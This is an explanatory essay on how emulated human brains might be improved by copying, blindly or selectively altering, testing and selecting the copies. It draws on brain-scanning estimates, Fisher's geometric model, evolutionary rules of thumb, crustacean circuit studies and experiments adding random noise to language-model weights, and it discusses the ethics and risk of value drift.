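# Improving emulated human brains by copying, changing and testing them

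## Emulated brains that can be copied but not understood

A whole brain emulation, which some writers call an upload, is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would, with the same memories and skills. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and much of the writing on the subject since the 1990s has been about what would happen if somebody did.

An emulation would be software, so its owners could save, copy and change it without knowing how the brain produces thought. They might improve it by making a thousand copies, altering each one differently, testing them all, keeping the best and repeating the process, though the copies would arguably be persons. Cattle breeders likewise improved their herds for millennia before anyone knew about genes.

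*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a scheme that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so because its parts act on one another as the brain's parts do, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write very much like the diarist, but if someone asks it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist would remember the event or recognise that it had no memory of it. Anyone who wants to alter a mind needs an emulation, because weakening a connection in it should do roughly what weakening that connection in the brain would do. Changing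 a number inside the diary model doesn't correspond to any particular change in the brain.

### A scan and a set of rules

Making an emulation requires a scan of a particular brain, showing which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and a model of how neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, treats these as largely separate problems.

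A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, describing the wiring takes about two petabytes, which is a large but manageable amount of data. Collecting it is harder. Microscopes have to resolve details of about 15 nanometers, which at present requires chemically fixing the brain, slicing it and imaging the slices, so the original does not survive. By the memo's estimate, imaging one human brain at current rates would take about 190,000 machine-years of electron microscopy. A method that swells the tissue first might reduce this to 16,000 if it were combined with faster optics that already exist.

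Running an emulation requires both the brain's wiring and rules for how it behaves over several timescales. A neuron reacts to its inputs within milliseconds, and physiologists can describe this well. The brain learns as synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and as new ones form and old ones disappear over days and weeks. The rules for these changes are much less certain, and most demonstrations so far keep the synapses fixed. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn. This makes it useless for the kind of search described above, because a copy that cannot take in anything new can hardly take a serious test.

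The memo compares the likely result of slightly wrong rules to a person after long use of a drug, who is recognizable but has altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. So anyone planning to alter an emulation would first have to ask how much errors in the rules had already changed it.

### Porting a program nobody can read

Neither the scan nor the rules requires a theory of thinking. The point goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (1994), in which the economist Robin Hanson compared making an upload to porting software, which means making a program run on a kind of machine it wasn't written for. The programmer must know exactly what each instruction means, but doesn't need to know why the original author put the instructions in that order.

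In Hanson's version, the instructions are small units of brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers first learn how each kind of unit changes its state in response to its neighbors. Then they take one real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the emulation should respond to the world as the original brain did. The system would be opaque in the sense that people could model and run its parts without knowing how those parts produce its abilities.

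Researchers can have every part of a system and still not understand it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) gives the example of the MOS 6502, a simple computer chip. Researchers had its complete wiring, roughly 3,510 transistors, and had verified every connection in simulation, but standard methods of analysis still failed to show what the chip was computing. The fault lay with the methods, because engineers designed the 6502 and know how it works. Nobody designed the brain, so researchers can't ask a designer how it works.

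Emulated brains could still be partly understood. People who had got the learning rules right would probably know a great deal about what drugs, hormones and genes do to single cells, and that knowledge would suggest places to intervene. But they would not know how cells together produce a clever idea.

### Worms, flies and the distance to a person

Researchers have not yet faithfully emulated even the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons whose wiring they mapped four decades ago. The adult fruit fly also has a complete wiring map, but maps of mouse and human brains cover only small samples. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest dense reconstruction for the mouse covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex. The largest human sample is about the same size, 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues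 consider both mouse and human emulation to be at the proof-of-concept stage.

Most of the recent excitement has been about the fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed a virtual fly that walked toward food, stopped to groom itself and ate, directed by a model with about 140,000 neurons. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the demonstration's limits. The walking came from controllers that had learned to imitate real flies, and a few neurons steered those controllers through links the team had chosen by hand. Learning, hormones and inner states such as hunger were largely missing.

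Two weeks after the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, a preprint described a network based on a worm's wiring that could make a digital fly's body walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike walking is therefore poor evidence that an emulation faithfully reproduces a fly's brain.

Better evidence came in October, when Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated the wiring of a fly's brain and nerve cord, 172,433 neurons in all, without training it for any task (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). In a simulated body, it reached 95% of 32 odor sources. When they shuffled the neurons' partners but kept each neuron's number of connections, the figure fell to 18%, so the performance depended on which neurons were connected to which. But when the team tested 15 pathways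 whose function biologists already know, only seven met every criterion set in advance. One pathway failed because the wiring map leaves out an electrical junction. An odor also activated 68% of the cells in a region where a living fly uses 5 to 10%, until the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength.

Size is becoming less of an obstacle to emulating a human brain. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, which is within a factor of two of a human brain. But there is no map of any human brain to load into it, so a simulator of that size cannot reproduce a particular person. A Stanford group wants to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether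 this is feasible or useful.

Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, has guessed that on optimistic assumptions the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, though it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo gives a broadly similar estimate, but says emulation could follow within several years if AI as capable as human researchers comes first.

### What a saved state allows

If someone does succeed in emulating a brain, the owners could save its state, a stored record of the emulation at one moment, and use it to start as many identical copies as they had hardware for. Hanson pictured reading the state out of one artificial brain and writing it into another. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed.

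Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described an economic use for copying. An employer regularly saves a worker's state and finds the saved state from when the worker was at their best. The employer starts a fresh copy from that state for every short job and deletes the copy when the job is done, so no copy is ever tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

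Saved states let an experimenter give the same emulated person a test for the first time more than once, which is impossible with a human volunteer. A volunteer tested on a drug on Tuesday and a sugar pill on Thursday has had practice by Thursday, or may have slept badly. With a saved state, the experimenter can change one copy and leave another unchanged, and the two have identical histories up to that point. Any later difference between them comes from the change or from chance events in the model, and the experimenter can average out the chance events by running the pair repeatedly.

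Reruns also let an experimenter recover easily from failure by stopping a copy that goes wrong, freeing its hardware and starting again from the record. Shulman considered this essential to making such experiments feasible. This convenience doesn't settle the moral question of whether stopping a copy is closer to killing someone or to erasing their memory of an evening.

### Choosing people, training them, altering them

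Because emulated brains are easy to copy, there are several different ways to search for better ones. The mildest is to choose whom to copy. Hanson expected investors to seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, and thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. This method doesn't alter the emulated brains, so it can't produce anyone better than the best volunteer.

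An employer could also vary the training by putting many copies of one person through different courses, then making the next batch from the copy that learned the most. Because the copies start out identical, the employer can compare the courses directly. The brains change only through ordinary learning.

Experimenters could also change the emulated brain itself, for example by strengthening a class of synapses or imitating the effect of a drug. Of the searches described here, this one is the most likely to produce an emulation outside the range of people who have ever lived. The lack of understanding is a serious problem here, because nobody can predict what a given change will do. The proposal at issue is this search over altered brains, though someone running it would probably vary the training as well.

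### Where the proposal came from

The earliest statements of this idea are a few lines each, in works about something else. In 1994, Hanson was writing about the economy that uploads would create, and he considered modifying their values rather than their intelligence. He argued that competition would favor uploads willing to work hard for little pay. Their values might shift even faster, he wrote, if someone tried crude methods on them, such as a software counterpart of mind-altering drugs "or even torture", and could restart each trial from exactly the same state. He did not advocate this, but thought that if it worked, someone would probably do it anyway. He also suspected that it would be unnecessary, since human values already vary enough to meet the market's demand.

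Shulman developed the aside into a procedure for increasing ability. He began with education. Experimenters could put thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different teaching methods, test them, use the best performers as the template for the next "generation" and delete the others. He then extended this approach to the brain itself, where experimenters could alter the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expected most such alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. Some discoveries might work only in copies of the same person, while others might also work in unrelated emulations.

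Shulman suggested that the millions of deleted emulations would agree to deletion because they belonged to a superorganism, the term in his title for a group of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He warned that under fierce competition, such groups might feel forced to adopt alterations that raised output but also raised the risk of insanity or changed values.

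In *Embracing competitive developments* (2011), the neuroscientist Randal Koene argued that an emulation gives access to every operation underlying a mind, so people could try gradual, tentative modifications, even to what the mind finds rewarding. He also cautioned that human intelligence might be so finely balanced that most modifications would endanger survival.

Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, joint work with Shulman, was mainly about whether emulations would make the arrival of advanced AI safer. She gave it at the AGI-11 conference, and MIRI (2014), the research institute where both had worked, later released the recording. In the talk she compared the brain to spaghetti code, programmers' slang for a program so tangled that nobody dares to change it. "If evolution can try variations, so can we," she said, and whoever found a version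 that worked could copy it at once to every available computer. The comparison is a little generous to the experimenters, who would have far less time than the hundreds of millions of years evolution took and would be responsible for their failures.

The scheme is an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many variations on a candidate solution, scores them, discards the poor ones and varies the survivors again. It suits an opaque system because it can be used without understanding why a good candidate is good, as long as there is a way to score it. Emulations could run one on copies of themselves to select for general intelligence, and the survivors might eventually be clever enough to design better changes than random ones. The weakness is that selection acts only on what the test measures, so the rest of the person, including their values, can drift.

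### One round of the search

A round consists of making altered copies, testing them and choosing which to copy next. Suppose, for illustration, that a round has 1,000 altered copies and each takes 100 test sessions. Each session lasts one subjective hour, which is an hour as the copy experiences it, however long the computer takes.

1. The experimenters pick a saved state, preferably of someone rested, able and willing. This is the baseline, the unaltered emulation with which they will compare everything else.
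2. They start 1,000 copies and make one or more changes to each, which turns each copy into a variant. A blind change is random, with no theory of what it will do. A targeted change has a precedent, such as a drug or a gene that already affects thinking in people, even if nobody knows how.
3. They run the variants briefly and stop those that cannot function. How many are left depends on how fragile brains are, which is a matter of dispute.
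4. Each remaining variant sits its 100 sessions, and so do some unaltered copies of the baseline. If the experimenters restart a variant from its own saved state before every session, practice and fatigue stay out of the scores.
5. They rank the variants. Since a top score can owe something to luck, they may give the leaders a fresh set of tasks before trusting the order.
6. The best variant becomes the new baseline. The experimenters store or delete the others and return to step 2.

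## What can be changed without understanding the brain

Experimenters can alter only what their emulation contains. They can't raise dopamine levels, for example, in a model that doesn't include dopamine. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models partly by how much of the brain's variety they include, from one kind of neuron and no chemical signaling up to diverse cell types and many interacting chemicals. The options below assume an emulation near the top of that scale.

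### From brain-wide settings to single synapses

| Level | Example of a change | Rough number of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 10% more dopamine everywhere | Hundreds |
| Region | More dopamine in the frontal cortex only | Thousands |
| Cell type | One class of inhibitory neuron fires more easily | Tens of thousands |
| Single synapse | One connection becomes 10% stronger | 170 trillion |
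| Cells | Delete a neuron or add one | 86 billion to delete, no fixed limit on additions |

The figures for regions and cell types come from assuming a few hundred regions and a few thousand types, with about ten settings each. Anatomists who divide the brain differently would get different totals.

Brain-wide settings are the easiest to explore. Most of them concern neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that adjust how neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues mention hundreds of such signals in the animals they cover. One round of 1,000 variants could test a hundred signals at ten strengths each. Psychiatric drugs also give some idea of what to expect. But one chemical does several jobs. Drugs that imitate dopamine ease the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, but some patients who take them become compulsive gamblers. Neurons also adjust to a drug over weeks,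 so in an emulation that includes this feedback, part of the change may wear off.

Adjusting each region separately avoids some of this. An experimenter could raise dopamine in the frontal cortex and leave the movement circuits alone, which no ordinary pill can do. Strokes, surgery and implanted electrodes provide some precedents for changing individual regions. But regions constantly drive one another's activity, so an overexcitable region can disturb its neighbors and, in the worst case, set off a seizure.

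A change to one cell type may affect millions of cells all over the brain. Many genes and drugs act at roughly this level. Researchers who simulated a fly's brain and nerve cord made a similar change by weakening one class of synapse. Electron microscopy shows a neuron's shape but very little of its chemistry, so without molecular labels in the scan, experimenters might not know which cells to change.

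Changing individual synapses would give experimenters the finest control, but they would have almost nothing to guide them. Altering one of 170 trillion synapses would probably make no measurable difference, and altering all of them at random would add noise to everything the person has learned. No drug or gene acts on only one synapse, so there are no precedents, and a discovery about one person's synapse would not apply exactly to anyone else. Ordinary teaching already adjusts synapses to suit what the person needs to learn.

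Experimenters could also delete cells, which might reduce the computing an emulation needs. People who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so an emulation might tolerate some deletion too. Adding cells is harder, because a new neuron needs connections and nobody would know which ones to give it. One cautious method, which engineers use to enlarge artificial networks, is to duplicate an existing neuron and halve the strength of both copies' outputs. The brain should then behave much as before, and the two copies can become different as it learns. It is not known whether an adult brain would make good use of the extra cells.

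The rules for learning are adjustable too, across the whole brain or for one region or cell type. If synapses strengthened faster, someone might learn a language more quickly but might also lose more of what they already knew. Such a change would have little effect until the copy had something to learn.

Experimenters could make any of these changes blindly, or use precedents, such as stimulant drugs, to target them. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) describes methylphenidate and amphetamine as drugs that can sustain focus while reducing relaxed, wandering thought. Experimenters could simulate higher doses than a doctor would prescribe, since an emulation has no heart or liver to damage, and they could confine the effect to one brain region. The drugs' known effects in people become a poorer guide the further experimenters depart from an ordinary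 dose.

### Genes, growth and matching parts

Many genes affect the brain by shaping how it grows, which limits their use for making targeted changes to an adult emulation. A gene variant might make a fetus produce more neurons in some region, or slow the pruning of synapses in childhood. By the time the brain is scanned, these effects are already part of its wiring. Even if the emulation represents genes, editing one would not redo that wiring.

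Some genes also act in adult cells, and experimenters could imitate those effects. For example, the COMT gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and a common variant of the gene affects how people think. An experimenter could copy the variant's adult effect by changing how fast dopamine breaks down in the emulation. But the emulated person would get this chemistry all at once, without having developed with it as people born with the variant do.

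To reproduce an effect on growth, experimenters would have to simulate a brain growing from the embryo onward. They would need a model of development, which neither the scan nor the rules for adult neurons provide. The result would also be a new child, with none of the scanned person's memories or skills.

Experimenters could combine changes more easily, because all variants of one scan contain the same neurons and synapses, apart from any that somebody has added or deleted. Suppose one variant does better because a certain cell type is more excitable, and another because its dopamine lasts longer. The experimenters can return to the saved state and make both changes, much as programmers apply two patches to one file. Merging what the two variants have learned is harder, because each stored what it learned as adjustments to a brain that had been altered differently.

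Two people's brains do not match up in this way, since a neuron in one has no exact counterpart in the other. Cattle breeders can combine the strengths of two animals because the animals' genes line up and a calf can grow from the mixture, but nobody can cross two adult brains. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) mentions research on "mind coalescence", the merging of previously separate minds, which would be far more ambitious than merging two lists of changes.

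### The odds for a random step

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher devised a geometric model of evolution that suggests how many settings to vary at once. Applied to an emulated brain, the model treats each independent setting as one dimension of a space. The best design is a point in that space, and the present brain lies at distance d from it. A blind change is a step of length r in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the brain closer to the best design.

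When there are many settings, a random step goes mostly sideways, and a sideways step increases the distance. To make up for this, the step must also carry the brain toward the best design by more than r²/2d. With n settings, the part of a random step that lies along the line to the best design follows roughly a bell curve, centered on zero, with a standard deviation of r/√n. Dividing the required amount by this standard deviation gives r√n/2d. The chance that a random step helps is therefore about

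1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give the result in this form for large n.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step is a tenth as long as the distance to the best design, so r/d = 0.1.

| Independent settings (n) | Chance that a step helps | Helpful variants expected among 1,000 |
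|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | About 310 |
| 1,000 | 6% | About 57 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 million | 0.0003 |

With 10,000 settings, the experimenters could expect one helpful variant in about 3,500 rounds. Making each step a tenth as long would raise the chance that a variant helps back to 31%. But even with perfect tests, the best of 1,000 variants would then close only about 0.03% of the distance to the best design, compared with nearly 3% with 100 settings and the original step.

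Biologists have met the same trade-off. Fisher concluded from his model that adaptation proceeds by very small steps, as Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) recount in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*. Motoo Kimura later showed that small improvements often die out by chance because they confer so little advantage, which favors steps of intermediate size. Errors in testing could similarly hide small improvements in emulations. H. Allen Orr found that adaptation in Fisher's model typically involves a few large steps and many small ones, with the expected size shrinking as adaptation proceeds. Experimenters might likewise start with fairly large changes and make smaller ones in later rounds.

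Varying a few coarse settings and leaving the individual synapses alone works only if the chosen settings matter more than most. Suppose a brain's shortcomings are spread evenly over 10,000 settings and the experimenters vary only 100 of them. The other 9,900 stay as they were, so the distance they can still close is only a tenth of d. A step of the original length is as long as that distance, and its chance of helping is again about 3 in 10 million. If the 100 settings accounted for all of the shortcomings, the chance would be 31%.

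Coarse settings may matter more than most, since drugs that shift a single chemical can noticeably change how people think. But mutations can also shift many of these settings, so natural selection has had a long time to tune them. Experimenters would therefore do best to look for settings that evolution tuned for a different purpose or environment from theirs.

### How far the model fits a brain

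Here, n is the number of independent ways in which a change can make the whole better or worse. Nobody knows what n would be for a human brain, and it need not be anywhere near 170 trillion. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011) evolved small artificial neural networks to reproduce curves of varying difficulty, then mutated them and measured in how many independent ways their outputs changed. This number depended mainly on how difficult the curve was, and networks of different sizes that had evolved on the same curve ended up with similar numbers. The largest network had 19 nodes, so this is only weak evidence about brains.

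Estimates of n for living things can also be low. Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch (2024), in *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation*, estimated n at about 9 from the hatch rates of hybrid sunfish. If n were also about 9 for an emulation, about 44% of the steps in the example above would help. But Schneemann and colleagues treat n as a summary of how mutations affect fitness, which can't always be read as a literal count of traits. A value estimated from fish hatch rates may be quite wrong for human reasoning.

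The model also assumes a single best design, although there may be several good ways to build a mind. If so, a change that makes matters worse at first could still lead to something better. Every step in the model has the same length and a random direction, and only the distance from the best design matters. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) points out that models of this kind usually let each mutation affect many or all traits, whereas most real mutations affect only a few. According to Nichol and colleagues, the penalty for having many traits is smaller when mutations affect only some of them. Changes to a single region or cell type might therefore face a smaller penalty than brain-wide changes.

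Fisher's formula gives the chance that a step helps, but not how much harm a failed step does, which could range from slight forgetfulness to constant seizures. Schneemann and colleagues describe versions of the model in which fitness stays high at first and then drops steeply as changes move further from the optimum. If brains are like this, a variant could seem fine even though one more small change might severely damage it.

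The same geometry shows how two changes that each help can do harm together. If a brain has slightly too little dopamine, either of two changes might correct this, but both together could leave it with too much. Hwang and colleagues found that such conflicts are mild far from the best design and generally grow stronger closer to it. They also counted the combinations of a fixed set of mutations that no single addition or removal would improve, and found that this number grew exponentially with the number of mutations. Twenty promising changes can be combined in about a million ways, and experimenters who added them one at a time could get stuck well short of the best combination.

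### Asking why people did not evolve that way

For targeted changes, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest a rule of thumb for finding settings that evolution has left far from the experimenters' ideal, which is to ask why humans have not already evolved the proposed enhancement. If nobody can give a good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

Evolution may not have made a change that would help us now because circumstances have changed. Our ancestors had to notice predators while doing other things, but an office worker mostly needs to concentrate on a page. People may also want something that did little for survival or reproduction, such as a gift for formal mathematics. Bostrom and Sandberg compare someone who modifies the brain for such a purpose to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn one into a crude rain collector.

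Evolution may also have been unable to produce the trait. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of silicon chips that assist neurons, which no organism could grow. In other cases the intermediate stages may be harmful. Our ancestors might have been safer without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so evolution may have had no safe way to shrink it gradually. Evolution may also have had too little time, since a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Someone altering an emulation could make several changes at once, without waiting for any of them to spread.

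Food supply is the limit that an emulation most clearly escapes. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and some 60% in newborns. Even a short mental effort lowers blood sugar by about 5%, and studies have found that raising it improves performance on demanding tasks. Our ancestors would have needed to find more food to support a brain that used more energy. An emulation runs on electricity, so its makers could hold the simulated blood sugar at whatever level works best or make some neurons more active.

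Another limit is the size of the skull, which must fit through the mother's pelvis at birth. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability across people at about 0.33 to 0.4, depending on the edition of their argument. An emulated brain doesn't have to fit inside anything, so the rule of thumb favors making it larger. But the correlation comes from people who grew up with their larger brains, so it's weak evidence about the effect of adding cells to an adult brain. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest increasing brain growth in the womb or prolonging it in infancy, but neither is possible for an emulation that starts from an adult scan.

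An emulation may also have less use for some of the brain's abilities. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that better abstract reasoning might be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell or for planning movements. An emulated programmer could perhaps work without either ability, though they might miss being able to smell.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves point out that an emulation with unlimited energy might still need sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists understand its other functions poorly. The rule of thumb depends on knowing why a feature exists, which is unknown for much of the brain. Plausible stories about ancestral life are also easy to invent and hard to check.

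A proposal can make evolutionary sense and still fail. Reducing people's appetite makes obvious sense now that food is plentiful, yet Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that efforts to do so had limited success despite considerable investment, and that their rule does not explain why.

Another objection is that the rest of the brain has adapted to its limits. Neurons that evolved with limited energy fire sparingly, and other neurons may depend on that sparse firing. In the simulated fly, the researchers had to correct a region where far too many cells responded to an odor. Giving an emulated brain unlimited energy could cause a similar problem, so experimenters might have to change several other settings before the extra energy helped.

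The rule also helps little with individual synapses, because experience shapes most of them during a person's life. The corresponding question would be why the person had not already learned to be the way the change would make them. Sometimes they never had a good teacher, and the experimenters could then give the copy lessons instead of editing its brain.

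## How often a blind change helps

Most of the changes that experimenters could make to a brain have no drug, gene or evolutionary argument to support them, so a long search would rely heavily on blind changes. People disagree about how many of those would help. Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations, that brains are too complex and poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganize an emulation "beyond a limited set of tweaks".

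Pessimists usually argue that the parts of a brain have adapted to one another, so a random change will nearly always break something. Optimists reply that brains can work well despite major abnormalities. People with oddly formed brains often lead ordinary lives, and some children walk, talk and go to school after surgeons have removed a hemisphere. Some studies have also found that mild electrical stimulation improves performance on narrow tasks, although results have been inconsistent.

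Hanson's position leaves some room for improving emulated brains. His mature emulation economy has 1,000 useful tweaks available. If each one raised output by 0.1%, and their effects multiplied without conflict, together they would multiply output by about 2.7. In a reply to readers reproduced in *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, Hanson wrote that emulations would eventually find ways to make their brains smarter, but that he was not sure it would make much difference. So part of his doubt is about how much extra intelligence would matter to the economy, not how often a blind change helps.

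### Surviving a change and gaining from it

The optimists' examples mostly show that a brain can survive a change, but a search also needs changes that make the brain better. The share of variants that survive doesn't determine how many improve. Suppose 950 of 1,000 variants work normally after a blind change, but none is cleverer. The experimenters have harmed few copies but found no improvements. If instead 900 variants fail within minutes and five of the remaining 100 are better than the baseline, the experimenters have harmed many more copies but made progress.

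Patients who live with one hemisphere are weaker evidence than they seem that a brain could even survive blind changes. Surgeons remove a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, usually in children, whose brains have years to reorganize. The diseased half may have been contributing little by the time of the operation. Patients still typically lose fine control of one hand and half of their field of vision. The surgeon also leaves the other hemisphere alone, whereas a blind change to every synapse alters the whole brain.

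Much smaller changes can do great harm if they affect the whole brain. Children with only one working copy of the gene SCN1A, which codes for a type of sodium channel, often develop severe epilepsy. A brain can apparently cope better with losing billions of neurons than with a shortage of one kind of channel. This may be because brains evolved to withstand common troubles such as injury, hunger and old age. An experimenter could make changes that no animal has ever faced.

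Head injuries are a crude natural experiment on random changes. Doctors have described a few dozen people who developed a talent for music, art or calculation after a brain injury or illness, but tens of millions of people injure their heads every year, so large improvements from random damage must be extremely rare. Smaller gains could go unnoticed, because hardly anyone takes a thorough set of mental tests before an accident. Injuries also only destroy or disrupt tissue, while an experimenter could strengthen parts of the brain too.

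For some purposes, the emulation only has to survive the change. In a passage quoted in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Hanson expected developers to try "multitudes of ways to cut corners" in running an emulation, checking each time that it stayed sane. A variant that thinks no better than the baseline but needs half the hardware would be a success. Hanson thought developers would easily find efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude at first, but that further gains would quickly become hard to find.

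### Twenty million versions of a small circuit

The best-known count of how many settings a nerve circuit can tolerate comes from simulations of a circuit in crabs and lobsters. Three groups of neurons in this circuit fire repeatedly in a fixed order to drive the stomach muscles that filter food. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder represented each group by one model cell. They used five or six versions of each cell and gave each of the seven synapses between the cells five or six possible strengths. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

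In about a fifth of the circuits, the cells fired in roughly the right pattern. About 2% of all the circuits, some 450,000, also fell within the ranges measured in real animals for features such as the length and timing of each burst. Even normal circuits with nearly the same rhythm could differ substantially in design, with a synapse that was strong in one being weak in another.

This can happen because a circuit has more settings than its behavior has features. Suppose ten settings determine three features of a rhythm. Keeping those features constant puts three constraints on the settings, which generally leaves seven independent ways to vary them. For example, a stronger current that pushes a cell to fire can offset a stronger current that holds it back. Consistent with this, later measurements showed that crabs with similar rhythms can differ severalfold in how much of a given channel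 they have.

The same arithmetic suggests why a brain might tolerate many blind changes but benefit from few. A change that stays within the seven free directions neither harms nor helps. Prinz, Bucher and Marder counted circuits that behaved normally, but had no measure by which a circuit could outperform a healthy lobster's.

A small blind change to a working circuit probably has a better than 2% chance of leaving it working, because it keeps most of what already works. The three researchers got the 2% figure by sampling the whole range of settings. A search still has to start from a saved state, because random settings would almost never produce a working brain. If a brain consisted of just ten independent circuits like this one, and someone set them all at random, the chance that all ten would work would be about 1 in 10^17.

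Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions can also break down differently under stress. Marder and colleagues later warmed this circuit in crabs. The circuits kept their rhythm in much the same way across the temperatures crabs normally encounter, but at higher temperatures they broke down differently from animal to animal. Two variants of an emulation might likewise seem identical until both were exhausted or frightened.

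### Random noise in language models

The closest thing to a large trial of blind changes to a thinking system was done on language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another and correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses. Developers normally improve a trained model by making many small, calculated corrections to these weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) instead added a small random number to every weight, without calculating which changes would help.

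Researchers made 500 altered copies of each of several models from one family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They tested the copies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. None of the smallest model's copies did as well as the original on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown. For the largest model, the figures were 64% on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown.

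These percentages include copies that merely equaled the original. Scores also vary by luck, so if the noise had no effect, roughly half of the copies would still have scored at least as well as the original. The 64% is therefore mostly evidence that a large model can tolerate noise that harms a small one. Gan and Isola also found better evidence of real improvement. The share of copies that beat the original by a set margin, such as five percentage points, grew with model size too, and the copies that did best on one set of problems often kept their advantage on new ones.

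This goes against what Fisher's model might suggest if every weight were an independent setting, since larger models would then have worse odds. Perhaps only a few directions of change matter for a given task. Gan and Isola cite work in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to just 13 parameters. They also describe the large models as sitting in a valley with many peaks nearby, whereas Fisher assumed a single peak.

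Besides the model's size, its starting ability mattered, because blind changes helped only models that already worked fairly well. When the researchers tried the method on untrained models, the scores stayed near zero. The method also failed to improve GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion weights.

### Random changes against ordinary training

Gan and Isola made 5,000 altered copies of a model, scored each on 200 problems and kept the best 50, which then answered new problems by majority vote. They compared the results with those of standard methods that used the same amount of computing for training. These included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely, and evolution strategies, which try small random changes and move the weights toward the ones that score well.

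Some of the results follow, as percentages of correct answers. The second column of figures is a useful check because it gives the unaltered model's score by majority vote over many answers to each question.

| Model and task | Unaltered | Unaltered, voting | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Best 50 altered copies, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
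| Llama 3.1 8B, competition math | 47.0 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, putting a story in order | 54.7 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, classifying chemical reactions | 38.5 | 43.2 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B base, programming | 29.1 | 39.1 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 |

On the two math tasks, the altered copies did far better than voting alone can explain. On the story and chemistry tasks, the unaltered model did slightly better by voting with itself, so those rows don't show that the changes helped. On the programming task, the random changes added little to voting, and both trained models did much better.

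Gan and Isola acknowledge that the comparison is also somewhat unfair to the trained models, since each gave a single answer while the altered copies had 50 votes. When the trained versions of the Olmo model also voted on Countdown, their scores rose to about 79%.

For emulations, the committee's result is less relevant than the single best model's, because each round of the search carries forward only the best variant. The single best language model usually beat the original too, but by much less than the 50 together. Someone could also use 50 variants of an emulated person as a committee, at 50 times the running cost. That might suit questions with one right answer, but it is harder to see how 50 people would write a report by majority vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* raises the same problem for language models that write freely.

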